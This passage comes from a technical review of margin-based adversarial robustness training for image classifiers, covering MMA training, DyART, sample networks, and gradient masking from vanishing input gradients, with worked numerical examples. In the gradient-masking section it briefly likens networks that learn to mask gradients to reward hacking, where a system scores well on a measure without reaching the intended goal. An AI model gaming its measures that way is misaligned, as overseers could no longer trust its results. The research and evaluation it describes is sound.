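Ding and colleagues built MMA (max-margin adversarial) training on this result. It increases the margin of each correctly classified example until the margin reaches a limit $d_{\max}$, and minimises ordinary cross-entropy on misclassified ones. Ding and colleagues usually set $d_{\max}$ above the radius they would use for adversarial training, for instance at 12/255, 20/255 or 32/255 on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity norm.

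They search for the boundary point with an attack they call adaptive-norm PGD:

1. Run PGD within a radius equal to the perturbation length found for this example the last time it appeared in training.
2. Keep only the direction of the resulting perturbation.
3. If the network still classifies the perturbed input correctly, search for the boundary farther out along that direction. If not, search between the input and the perturbed input.
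4. Return the point where the line crosses the boundary, and store its distance for the next time.

In the linear example, PGD with a radius of 1 moves the input to (1.4, 0.2), where the gap is still 5, so the search continues outwards and finds the boundary at distance 2. With a radius of 3, PGD crosses the boundary, and the search goes back to the same point. PGD determines the direction of the perturbation, and the line search cannot correct it. The search is a separate component, so a different minimum-norm attack could replace it.

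The logit gap caused trouble in training because its gradient jumps whenever the best competing class changes. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum over the other classes with a smooth version. The result is the soft logit gap:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = z_y(x) - \ln \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j(x)}.$$

With $K$ classes, $\tilde f$ is at most the logit gap and at least the logit gap minus $\ln(K-1)$. The soft boundary, where $\tilde f$ is zero, therefore lies on the near side of the real one, and the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin. On the soft boundary, the network gives the true class a probability of exactly one half. With ten classes, the true class's logit can still exceed the next largest there by up to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

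The training loss is then the cross-entropy at the soft boundary point, with the point held constant during differentiation. Ding and colleagues prove that the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the negative soft gap multiplied by one minus the probability of the true class. On the soft boundary, this factor is one half for every example, so replacing the negative soft gap with cross-entropy only halves the gradient.

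MMA training leaves out the division by $\|g^*\|$ that appears in the exact gradient of the margin. Each example's update therefore has the right direction but is too large by a factor proportional to its input-gradient norm. If two examples have norms of 5 and 50 at the boundary, the second has ten times as much influence relative to the first as it would under the exact gradient. Xu and colleagues consider this a flaw because MMA training then no longer follows the gradient of the average margin.

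The final version also includes cross-entropy on the unaltered images. Misclassified images have a weight of 1, correctly classified ones 1/3, and boundary points 2/3, provided the distance is below $d_{\max}$. Without the extra term, the loss became so flat around the training images that it was difficult to find the boundary with PGD.

### The sample network

Atzmon and colleagues wanted to use boundary points in any loss function that depends on their positions. This requires writing the position as a function of the weights. For a boundary point $p$ found with the current weights $\theta_0$, they use

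$$p(\theta) = p - \frac{g^*}{\|g^*\|^2}\, f(p; \theta),$$

where $g^*$ is the input gradient at $p$ for the weights $\theta_0$, held constant. At $\theta = \theta_0$ the gap is zero and the formula returns $p$. For slightly different weights, it returns a point that has moved along the input gradient just far enough to stay on the boundary, to first order.

The formula is a DeepFool step that starts on the boundary instead of at the training example, with a stop-gradient on the input gradient. The stop-gradient drops a term of the derivative that is proportional to the logit gap. This makes the derivative incomplete at the training example but not on the boundary, where the gap is zero.

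In the linear example, changing the weights from (3, 4) to (3.1, 4) raises the gap at the old boundary point (0.8, −0.6) to 0.08. The formula moves the point by −(0.08/25)·(3, 4), a distance of 0.016 away from the input. The true margin rises by nearly the same amount, from 2 to 2.0156.

Atzmon and colleagues call this a sample network, since it consists of the classifier plus one fixed linear layer. For each point, the program stores only $g^*/\|g^*\|^2$, which has as many values as the input, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Storing the derivative of the position directly would take at least one value per weight, or about 11 million for the ResNet-18 they used.

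They describe finding the points with a generalised Newton iteration, which is the same as DeepFool when the function has a single output. For the robustness experiments, they instead used false position, another root-finding method, with up to 40 iterations per batch. If the search fails to reach the boundary, they keep the point anyway and constrain it to stay at its current value of $f$.

Their robustness loss is a hinge like that of Elsayed and colleagues, and the same formula covers correctly classified and misclassified examples. The loss uses the change in a single pixel value, the one with the largest entry in the input gradient at the boundary point, instead of the l-infinity distance. This change can't exceed the l-infinity distance, so pushing it above a target also pushes the distance to that point above the target. They used the same construction to build a version of the SVM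 loss for deep networks and to fit surfaces to 3D scans, where the level set is the surface.

The sample network works for any boundary point, not just the nearest one. Xu and colleagues criticise the method for this, because moving a more distant part of the boundary does not necessarily increase the margin. While revising their paper, Atzmon and colleagues found that their networks were less robust to PGD on the logit gap than to PGD on cross-entropy. They attribute this to large input gradients that training creates at the boundary.

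### DyART

Xu and colleagues use the exact gradient, including the division by $\|g^*\|$, in a method they call dynamics-aware robust training, or DyART. For a shrinkage function $h$ applied to the margin, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta h(d) = \frac{h'(d)}{\|g^*\|_q}\, \nabla_\theta f(x^*).$$

A program can compute the penalty's gradient by multiplying the logit gap at the boundary point by the constant $h'(d)/\|g^*\|_q$ and running a normal backward pass. The same formula gives the change in any example's margin for any weight update, and Xu and colleagues also used it to study how adversarial training moves the boundary.

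They find the boundary point with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which repeatedly projects the input onto a linear approximation of the boundary, like DeepFool, but with a bias towards the original input. With the exact boundary, FAB needs an input gradient for every competing class at each iteration. Xu and colleagues avoid this with a soft logit gap that has a temperature $\beta$:

$$\tilde{f}_\beta(x) = z_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\beta z_j(x)}.$$

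This is a single function, so each iteration takes one backward pass regardless of the number of classes. With $K$ classes, the true class leads by at most $\ln(K-1)/\beta$ on the soft boundary. Xu and colleagues use $\beta = 5$, so the maximum lead is 0.44 with ten classes, compared with 2.2 in MMA training, and 1.06 with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet.

The soft margin exists only where the soft logit gap is positive, so DyART applies no margin penalty to misclassified examples, and an untrained network would give it almost nothing to work with. Xu and colleagues therefore start with a burn-in of 10 epochs of ordinary training. After that, one update works as follows:

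1. Compute the cross-entropy on all images in the batch.
2. For each image with a positive soft gap, run 20 iterations of FAB to find the nearest soft boundary point.
3. Compute the input gradient at that point and its dual norm.
4. Add the weight gradient of the soft gap at that point, multiplied by $\lambda h'(d)/\|g^*\|_q$, to the gradient of the cross-entropy.
5. Clip the total gradient and update the weights.

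DyART's search takes 40 passes, counting one forward and one backward pass per iteration, and the rest of the computation brings the total to about 45. That is roughly a third of the 122 passes that *deepdefense.pytorch* uses for five DeepFool steps, although DyART takes four times as many steps. With the exact boundary and ten classes, the search alone would take about 200 passes.

The shrinkage function is $h(d) = e^{-\alpha d}/\alpha$ below a cutoff $r_0$ and zero above it. Xu and colleagues chose an exponential because it gives small margins more weight. This effect is weak with their CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$. The weight $e^{-\alpha d}$ falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cutoff, so $h$ is nearly linear in that range and all margins below the cutoff get almost equal weight. On Tiny-ImageNet, with $\alpha = 5$ and $r_0 = 32/255$, the weight falls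 to 0.53 at the cutoff.

An experiment by Brooks and colleagues fits this calculation. They replaced the hinge in the loss of Elsayed and colleagues with the DyART exponential. Robustness against a PGD-type attack barely changed with $\lambda$ still at 25, but rose sharply when they also raised $\lambda$ to 1,000. The larger $\lambda$ is the more likely cause of the gain, although Brooks and colleagues credit the exponential.

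### How much the second-order term matters

Yan et al. and Elsayed et al. each tested the stop-gradient on MNIST and reached different conclusions. Yan et al. used the same fully connected network as in their comparison of shrinkage functions. They trained it with the MIN rule, the exponential shrinkage function and up to six DeepFool steps. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Test error on unaltered images |
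|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.79% ± 0.06 |
| Penalty with stop-gradient | 1.46% ± 0.04 |
| Penalty with full gradient | 0.90% ± 0.03 |

The stop-gradient version achieved only 37% of the improvement, and the difference between the two versions is many times the standard deviation. Yan and colleagues explain that, with a constant denominator, the penalty only increases the logits relative to a fixed scale, which gives it less control over distances in the input space.

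Elsayed and colleagues found only a "minimal difference in accuracy" between the two versions on MNIST and much higher memory use with the full gradient, but they give no figures for this comparison.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement, the simplest being that Elsayed's network had little room to improve. It had two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, and it reached 99.4% accuracy on the full training set both with cross-entropy alone and with the margin loss. If the penalty doesn't change the accuracy, the choice of gradient can't change it much either. Yan and colleagues' fully connected network started with about three times as many errors.

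Elsayed and colleagues also applied their penalty at the hidden layers, and those models did better than models with the penalty only at the input. The stop-gradient discards less of the penalty's gradient at hidden layers. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the logit gap with respect to a hidden layer's output depends on the weights above that layer, but depends on the weights below it only through the activation pattern. The denominator is therefore locally constant with respect to the lower weights, and treating it as a constant changes nothing for them. The shortcut affects only the output layer's weights when the penalty is at the last hidden layer, but affects every layer when the penalty is at the input.

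The number of steps matters too, but it's hard to say in which direction. Elsayed and colleagues use a single step, where the missing term is largest. With several steps, the result depends on what the program treats as constant. In the circle example, treating only the input gradients as constants gives nearly the right derivative after three steps. If the program also treats the intermediate points as constants, the contributions of the steps add up to about 2.14, more than four times the right value of 0.5. Yan and colleagues describe the ablation once as blocking the gradient through $\nabla f$ and once as treating the entries of the perturbation as constants, so they may have done either.

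The constants may also have favoured the full gradient. The stop-gradient version usually has a larger norm and points partly along the weights, so its best $\lambda$ is probably different. The description of the ablation doesn't mention a new search for $\lambda$, $c$ and $d$. A better $\lambda$ could narrow the gap of 0.56 percentage points, but is unlikely to close it on its own.

Yan and colleagues also reimplemented the method of Elsayed and colleagues with a single step and a threshold. The reimplementation had a higher error than the stop-gradient version of their own method, so the shortcut does not fully explain the difference between the two methods.

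Both groups compared the gradients by accuracy on unaltered images. Brooks and colleagues measured robustness, using a VGG-16 (a 16-layer convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. They started with the stop-gradient loss of Elsayed and colleagues at the input layer and tried adding DyART's burn-in, exponential, FAB search and soft boundary. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, every stop-gradient variant had accuracy at or near 0% at a radius of 8/255, while DyART reached 33.24%.

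They suspect that the more accurate gradient of the margin is responsible. Their results with FAB support this, since replacing the linearised distance with a FAB estimate made the network less robust to the PGD-type attack even though the estimate was more accurate. With a hinge, the distance only determines whether an example is below the threshold, so a better estimate helps little if the update still points in the wrong direction.

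But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. No stop-gradient variant combined all the other parts of DyART, and the FAB variants kept $\lambda$ at 25, while DyART used 1,000. A clean test would run DyART twice with the same settings, taking the weight gradient at the boundary point in one run and at the training example in the other.

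## What happens when the input gradient vanishes

The linearised distance, the DeepFool step and the weight gradient of the perturbation norm all have the norm of the input gradient in a denominator. If the logit gap hardly changes around a training example, the input gradient is small and all three can become very large, even when the decision boundary is close.

### How fast the terms grow

With $f$ for the logit gap and $g$ for its input gradient, the linearised distance is $f/\|g\|$, and its weight gradient is

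$$\frac{1}{\|g\|} \nabla_\theta f \;-\; \frac{f}{\|g\|^2} \, M^\top u.$$

The distance and the first term grow in proportion to $1/\|g\|$. The second term, which contains the second derivatives, is multiplied by $1/\|g\|^2$. If the gap is 1 and the norm falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the distance rises from 10 to 100 and the factor multiplying $M^\top u$ rises from 100 to 10,000. $M^\top u$ often shrinks as the norm falls, which offsets part of this growth.

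### Where small input gradients come from

Functions such as tanh level off for large inputs, so a network that ends in one has a small input gradient wherever its output is close to 1 or −1. A ReLU unit with output zero doesn't respond to small changes in the input, so if every unit in a layer is inactive, the logits are constant around that input and the gradient is exactly zero. This should be rare in wide layers, where a single active unit is usually enough to prevent it.

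Small gradients also arise when a program uses probabilities instead of logits. With two classes and a logit gap of $m$, the difference between the two probabilities is $\tanh(m/2)$. At a gap of 6, the true class has a probability of 99.75%, and the difference changes about a hundredth as fast as at the boundary. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17.

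*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero input gradients in two networks trained on voting data. Their outputs were often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, which the paper attributes to floating-point arithmetic on GPUs. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a similar effect in many conventionally trained models, whose loss is so small that attacks that use it fail. Correcting for this lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, by 8.71% without weight decay and 4.48% with it.

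Both findings concern attacks on the classification loss. A penalty computed from logits avoids the small gradients that this loss can cause, but the logits can also become nearly constant near the data.

### When the norm is exactly zero

A zero norm causes a separate failure, because the l2 norm has no derivative at zero. Elsewhere, its derivative with respect to $g$ is $g/\|g\|$, a vector of length 1, but at zero this expression is 0/0.

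Some programs compute the norm as the square root of a sum of squares. In the backward pass, the derivative of the square root is infinite at zero and the derivative of the squares is zero. Their product in floating-point arithmetic is NaN ("not a number"), though other implementations return zero instead. Because the program sums the weight gradients over the batch, one NaN can ruin the weights in a single update. Multiplying that example's loss by zero doesn't help, since the backward pass then multiplies zero by infinity.

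The DeepFool step fails too. For example, let $f(x) = 1 - 2\max(0, -x)$, which equals 1 for all positive $x$ and crosses zero at −0.5. At $x = 1$ the margin is 1.5, but the gradient is zero and the step is 0/0. Adding $10^{-6}$ to the denominator makes the result finite, but its value depends on the formula. The linearised distance becomes $1/10^{-6} = 10^6$, while the DeepFool step becomes $0/10^{-6} = 0$, so the perturbation has norm zero. An exponential penalty would give the example almost no weight with the linearised distance and the largest possible weight with the DeepFool step.

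### A function whose margin never changes

Let $f(x) = \tanh(kx)$ with a single positive weight $k$, and let the input be $x = 1$. The function is zero only at $x = 0$, so the margin is 1 for every $k$. The gradient at the input is $k/\cosh^2 k$, and the linearised distance is

$$\frac{\tanh k}{k/\cosh^2 k} = \frac{\sinh k \cosh k}{k} = \frac{\sinh(2k)}{2k}.$$

| k | f at the input | Input gradient | Linearised distance | Margin |
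|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 6.82 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.030 | 33.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 1,101 | 1 |

DeepFool returns the same wrong values. With $k = 3$, its first step moves the input from 1 to −32.6. This changes the sign of $f$, so the loop stops and returns a perturbation of size 33.6, or 34.3 with the overshoot.

In the circle example, $f$ becomes flatter towards the boundary, so each step stops short and the next one adds to it. Here, $f$ becomes steeper towards the boundary, so the first step overshoots and DeepFool stops. DeepFool therefore corrects underestimates of this kind but not overestimates.

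The example also describes a linear classifier with logit gap $2kx$ whose penalty uses the difference between the two probabilities. Computing the penalty from the logits instead gives a distance of $2k/2k = 1$, which is correct for every $k$. This works only when the last operation causes the flattening.

### Flattening as a way to satisfy the penalty

At $k = 3$, the derivative of the linearised distance with respect to $k$ is 56.0, although the margin doesn't depend on $k$. The first term of the weight gradient contributes 0.33 of this and the second-derivative term contributes 55.7. Training can therefore lower a penalty on correctly classified examples without moving the boundary, by making the function flatter near the data and steeper elsewhere. The classification loss doesn't prevent this, since a larger $k$ also raises $f$ at the input.

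This is gradient masking. The gradient at the data misleads attacks that rely on it, but the adversarial examples are as close as before. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, notes that networks can learn to mask their gradients even when no part of the defence was designed to do so, and cites a comparison with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving the intended goal. In training with this penalty, the measure is the DeepFool norm.

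The stop-gradient version keeps only the first term, so its derivative at $k = 3$ is 0.33. It still raises $k$, but much more slowly. The boundary-point formula gives a derivative of exactly zero, because $f(0) = 0$ for every $k$.

Label smoothing, which trains a network towards probabilities slightly below 1, may also suppress the gradients that attacks use. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) argues that it does so by making the loss smooth only close to the training data, and that this inflates the measured robustness.

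### What the exponential does to the blow-up

The shrinkage function determines how much of this false gradient reaches the weights. The table shows the size of the penalty's derivative with respect to $k$, before multiplying by $\lambda$. The exponential columns use the constants that worked best with the MIN rule on MNIST, which give a penalty of $e^{-2s}$ for a correctly classified example with perturbation norm $s$ and $e^{s}$ for a misclassified one. The misclassified example is at $x = -1$, where the norm is the same.

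| k | Linear penalty | Exponential, correct | Exponential, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 12 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.00002 | 9,400 |
| 3 | 56 | 7 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

For correctly classified examples, the exponential shrinks much faster than the false gradient grows, so the updates stay small. However, the example then contributes almost nothing to the penalty. At $k = 2$, it is weighted as if it were 6.8 from the boundary, although it is only 1 away.

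For misclassified examples, the exponential multiplies the false gradient by another huge number. The resulting update decreases $k$, which makes the function steeper at the data, but the update is far too large to be useful. When $k$ is above about 3.6, the penalty itself exceeds the largest 32-bit number. The problem mainly affects networks with many misclassified examples, including any network early in training.

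### Tests that expose the masking

The simplest test is a line search from the perturbed input back towards the original. In the tanh example with $k = 3$, DeepFool's end point is 33.6 from the input. Halving the interval 20 times locates the boundary to within 0.00004, and each halving takes one forward pass. The search uses only the sign of $f$, so it works even where $f$ is flat. If the search makes the perturbation much shorter, the reported norm was too large.

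PGD also finds the boundary at $k = 3$, because it uses the gradient's direction, not its size. It fails only when the computed gradient is zero. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens when $k$ is above about 9, because tanh rounds to 1 at the input. A DeepFool-based estimate can therefore be far too large at values of $k$ well below those where ordinary PGD stops working.

If the gradient is zero, an evaluation needs attacks that don't use it. SPSA, one such attack, estimates the slope from the loss at random points near the input. If the loss rounds to the same number at all of these points, SPSA can fail too, and an attack has to try larger changes directly. At $k = 10$ in the example, changing the input from 1 to −0.1 flips the sign even though the computed gradient is zero.

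Gomes uses a checklist of warning signs, the first three of which come from earlier work:

- an attack without gradients does better than one with them;
- an attack with no limit on distance fails on some images;
- accuracy stays the same when the attacker may make larger changes;
- a one-step attack does much worse than stronger ones.

Plotting the loss also helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss over a plane through the image, defined by a direction towards an adversarial example and a random direction perpendicular to it. The defence's loss surface was full of spikes and local minima, which trap gradient-based attacks. A function like tanh would instead show a plateau followed by a steep drop.

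Gomes found that in masked networks the loss rises sharply close to the data and then falls again, and therefore proposed a large average gradient norm as an automatic sign of masking. This measure would miss a flattened loss, which has a small gradient norm.

### Evidence from trained networks

The tanh example shows that flattening can satisfy the penalty, but a deep network may not behave this way. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) provides some evidence. It reports no masking in networks trained with a direct penalty on large input gradients, after checks with gradient-free attacks and certified lower bounds on robustness. The bounds require a small loss gradient at the data and a limit on how quickly the gradient can change nearby. The tanh function meets only the first condition, since with $k = 3$ its slope is 0.03 at the input and 3 at the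 boundary.

Gomes tested three ResNet-18 or WideResNet networks trained with a penalty on the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, and none showed signs of gradient masking. With the strongest penalty, accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 was 13% under PGD, 22% under SPSA and 10% under AutoAttack. These figures are consistent with each other but show only modest robustness. A network adversarially trained at that radius did better, with 27.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images.

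These results don't transfer fully to perturbation-norm penalties. A penalty on the squared gradient norm has a slope of $2\|g\|$, so the benefit of reducing the gradient further disappears as the gradient shrinks. With a linear shrinkage function, the slope of the linearised distance has magnitude $f/\|g\|^2$, so the benefit grows instead. With an exponential shrinkage function, the benefit also disappears for correctly classified examples, but only once their estimated distance is large.

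Yan and colleagues did not test for gradient masking with gradient-free attacks. Their 2018 paper leaves black-box attacks to future work, and their 2019 paper estimates margins only with DeepFool, so an inflated perturbation norm would be mistaken for a larger margin. Some of the gain in robustness is probably real, because the 2018 networks also resisted Carlini and Wagner's attack better. The relative improvement was smaller than under DeepFool, however.

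Elsayed and colleagues plotted distances that seem inflated. For CIFAR-10 test images, the average linearised distance at the input layer was about 100 with their loss and about 70 with cross-entropy. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than about 55 apart in l2. The averages could still be plausible in the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or with a different pixel scale.

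### What the safeguards do

Elsayed and colleagues add $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ to the denominator in all their experiments. In the tanh example with $k = 3$, this changes the denominator from 0.029598 to 0.029599 and leaves the distance at 33.6. The constant has a noticeable effect only when the gradient norm is around $10^{-6}$, which requires $k$ of about 8. The constant prevents division by zero, but the distance can still be a million times the logit gap.

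The position of the constant matters for double backpropagation, because the norm in $\varepsilon + \|g\|$ still has no derivative at zero. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by applying a stop-gradient to the norm, so that it is never differentiated. A program that does differentiate the norm can use $\sqrt{\|g\|^2 + \varepsilon^2}$ instead, whose derivative at zero is zero.

They also clip the loss at a threshold, which they found improves stability when the denominator is small. The loss of a correctly classified example is already between zero and the target distance $\gamma$, so a threshold above $\gamma$ affects only misclassified examples, whose loss has no upper limit. Once such an example exceeds the threshold, its margin loss is constant and has zero gradient, so only the cross-entropy still trains the network on it.

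A hinge limits how far flattening can lower the loss. In the tanh example, the loss reaches zero at $k$ of about 1.1 when $\gamma = 2$, but only at about 4 when $\gamma = 200$. Elsayed and colleagues used thresholds of 200 or 1,000 on MNIST and between 5,000 and 20,000 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no change to a CIFAR-10 image is larger than 3,072 even in l1, so at the input layer the hinge could reach zero only for examples whose distances are overestimated.

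Yan and colleagues scale gradients down to norm 10 when they exceed it, to avoid very large updates and a drift away from the classification loss. This limits the size of the update but leaves its direction unchanged. If one misclassified example contributes a gradient of norm $2 \times 10^{16}$ and the classification loss contributes one of norm 1, scaling the total to norm 10 shrinks the classification loss's contribution to a norm of about $5 \times 10^{-16}$. Clipping doesn't remove a NaN either, because the norm of a gradient that contains a NaN is also NaN.

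Gomes tested one network trained with weight-gradient clipping and no other special treatment, and it showed signs of masking. Its accuracy was 41% under SPSA, 11.5% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. This is weak evidence against clipping in general, since it comes from a single network.

Yan and colleagues cut off large norms when they use the inverse shrinkage function, and this cutoff works like clipping the loss. Above it, the penalty is constant, so a misclassified example in a flat region again contributes gradient only through the classification loss. The cutoff would also prevent the exponential from overflowing.

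Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2020), in *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the input gradient by measuring the distance to the boundary at the last layer. They argue that the linear approximation in input space loses accuracy very quickly away from the boundary. At the last layer, the denominator is the norm of the difference between two classes' weight vectors, which is the same for every image and so cannot vanish for only some of them. Training could enlarge these distances by scaling up the layer's input, so the method divides them by the largest input norm in the batch. However, a large distance at the last layer doesn't guarantee a large margin in the input space.

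### Bisection to the boundary

In the tanh example, a line search after DeepFool corrects the norm from 33.6 to 1. To correct the weight gradient too, the program has to compute it at the boundary point. If it instead multiplies the DeepFool perturbation by the factor found in the search, 1/33.6, and treats this factor as a constant, the derivative of the norm with respect to $k$ is 56.0/33.6 = 1.67 instead of zero, so training still flattens the function.

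If the input gradient is exactly zero, the attack has no direction to search along. Flattening the network's output around the images can also weaken the attack, so Ding and colleagues added cross-entropy on the unaltered images to MMA training. They attacked 50 training images and 50 test images with PGD at a radius of 8/255, kept the images on which the attack failed, and measured the logit gap along the line from each image to its perturbed version. The gap changed less along these lines in a network trained only on boundary points and misclassified images than in one trained with fixed-radius adversarial training.

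Most of the curves were steeper with the added cross-entropy. SPSA then found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed on 100 test images for any of the l-infinity networks.

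## How the penalty differs from adversarial training at a fixed radius

Let $m(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest logit gap that an attacker can reach within distance $\varepsilon$ of a training example. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it equals the example's own gap, and it never increases with $\varepsilon$, because a larger radius only gives the attacker more choices. Fixed-radius adversarial training raises $m$ at one chosen $\varepsilon$, while the perturbation-norm penalty increases the $\varepsilon$ at which $m$ crosses zero.

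In the linear example, with weights (3, 4), zero bias and the input (2, 1), the curve is $m(\varepsilon) = 10 - 5\varepsilon$, which crosses zero at the margin, $\varepsilon = 2$.

### Why a fixed radius needs no derivative of the attack

In adversarial training at a fixed radius, the weight gradient can ignore how the worst input within the radius moves when the weights change. The attack searches the same ball whatever the weights are, and at the old weights no input in that ball has a higher loss than the old worst input. Moving the input can therefore raise the loss only in combination with the weight change, and for a small weight change this effect is too small to appear in the first derivative. Danskin's theorem is the formal version of this argument. The training program can treat the worst input as a constant and run an ordinary backward pass at that input.

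With a radius of 1, the worst input in the linear example is (1.4, 0.2), and the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights at that point is also (1.4, 0.2). Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 should therefore raise the smallest gap by 0.14, from 5 to 5.14. The exact new value is 5.139. The worst input moves by about 0.016, but this hardly affects the gap because the move is almost at right angles to the weight vector.

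The same shortcut fails for the margin. If the program treats the perturbation as a constant, its norm is also a constant, and the derivative with respect to the weights is zero. The attacker must reach the set of inputs with a gap of zero or less. Ding and colleagues point out that Danskin's theorem does not apply because this set changes with the weights. After the same weight change, the gap at the old boundary point is positive, so the attacker has to go a little farther. The penalty's gradient must account for this extra distance, either by differentiating through the attack or with the boundary-point formula derived earlier.

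With the boundary-point formula, the two methods are quite similar in practice, because both find a perturbed input, hold it constant and take the weight gradient there. The table shows the effect of moving the weights by 0.447 along the gradient of the gap at each point.

| Radius | Input where the gradient is taken | Gap there | New weights | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | 5 | (3.443, 4.063) | 2.056 |
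| 2, the margin | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (3.358, 3.732) | 2.081 |
| 3 | (0.2, −1.4) | −5 | (3.063, 3.557) | 2.063 |

All three steps turn the weight vector in the same direction. The step for radius 1 also lengthens the vector and the step for radius 3 also shortens it, but neither change moves the boundary. The step that uses the gradient at the boundary point only turns the vector.

Fixed-radius training also weights examples through its cross-entropy loss, which multiplies the gradient of the gap by one minus the probability of the true class at the perturbed input. With two classes, this factor is 0.007 at a gap of 5, 0.5 at the boundary and 0.993 at a gap of −5. Training therefore gives almost no weight to examples whose margin is well above the radius, and nearly full weight to examples that the attack moves far past the boundary. The radius partly determines how much each example counts,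 as the shrinkage function does in a perturbation-norm penalty.

### A rising floor or a rising ceiling

Ding and colleagues worked out what fixed-radius training does to the margin of a single example. Let $m_0$ be the smallest gap within the radius before a weight update, and consider the distance the attacker must cover to bring the gap down to $m_0$. If the update raises the smallest gap within the radius, this distance cannot shrink. How it relates to the margin depends on the radius:

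- if the radius equals the margin, $m_0$ is zero and the distance is the margin itself;
- if the radius is smaller than the margin, $m_0$ is positive, and the distance is a lower bound on the margin before and after the update;
- if the radius is larger than the margin, $m_0$ is negative, and the distance is an upper bound.

In the linear example, the distance to the nearest point where the gap is 5 rises from 1 to 1.117 after the step for radius 1, which is below the margin. After the step for radius 3, the distance to the nearest point where the gap is −5 rises from 3 to 3.128, which is above the margin.

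The result assumes that the loss is the logit gap, that this gap is continuous in the input, and that the update lowers the true worst loss within the radius, not only the loss at the point the attack found. For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues obtain an approximate version using the soft logit gap, whose gradients point in the same direction as those of cross-entropy. This version requires a suitable step size and a radius no larger than the distance to the soft boundary, which is closer to the input than the real one.

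Adversarial training at a fixed radius can raise the lower bound on the margin while reducing the margin itself. For example, let $f(x) = wx + b$ with $w = 1$, $b = 2$ and the input 1, so the margin is 3. With a radius of 0.25, the worst input is 0.75, and the gradient with respect to $(w, b)$ there is (0.75, 1). Adding a tenth of this gradient to the weights gives $w = 1.075$ and $b = 2.1$. The smallest gap within the radius rises from 2.75 to 2.91 and the lower bound from 0.25 to 0.40, but the margin falls to 2.95.

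Adversarial training with a large radius can also reduce the margin. With $w = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, the margin of the input 1 is 0.5. For a radius of 4, the worst input is −3, and the gradient of the gap with respect to $(w, b)$ is (−3, 1). Adding a thirtieth of this gradient gives $w = 0.9$ and $b = -0.467$. The smallest gap within the radius rises from −3.5 to −3.17, but the margin falls to 0.48.

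If adversarial training uses a radius below the margin and an update raises the smallest gap within that radius, every input inside the radius keeps the right label, so the radius remains a lower bound on the margin. The penalty gives no such guarantee, because the norm of an approximate minimal perturbation is only an upper bound on the margin, and the margin can shrink towards zero while that bound rises.

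### Choosing a radius, or one for each example

Most margins are near zero at the start of training, so with a large radius almost every example starts in the upper-bound case. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity norm. A network trained at a fixed radius of 24/255 reached 10.9% accuracy on unaltered images, about the same as guessing. When the radius instead grew linearly from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, the accuracy was 58.4%. This fits the theory well, although a gradual increase in difficulty might also help for other reasons.

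MMA training takes the idea further and gives each example its own radius, namely its current estimated margin. This also makes the result less dependent on a number chosen in advance:

| Setting | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.1% |
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 68.9% |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 10.9% |
| MMA, limit 12/255 | 88.6% |
| MMA, limit 20/255 | 86.6% |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.4% |

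The comparison slightly favors MMA training, since its limit $d_{\max}$ only decides when an example drops out of the loss. In the network trained with a limit of 32/255, about 10% of the test images were still classified correctly under attacks at 20/255, so raising the limit from 20/255 to 32/255 can change the treatment of only a small share of images. Still, setting the limit far too high lowers accuracy by a few points, whereas setting a fixed radius far too high produces a useless network.

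Ding and colleagues also tracked the l2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 in a network trained at a fixed radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% in one trained with MMA and a limit of 3. Some images in the fixed-radius network had margins above 2.5. Ding and colleagues conclude that training at a fixed radius improves the easy examples and "gives up" on the hard ones. But 2.5 is a large radius, five times the 0.5 used in the l2 experiment described at the start. The theory predicts trouble at such a large radius, and the comparison doesn't show how much training at a moderate radius neglects hard examples.

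Giving each example its own radius does not always help. On MNIST with the l-infinity norm, fixed-radius training failed at 0.45, but gradually increasing the radius worked, and MMA training brought no further benefit. Ding and colleagues suspect that the task is easy enough for one radius schedule to suit all images.

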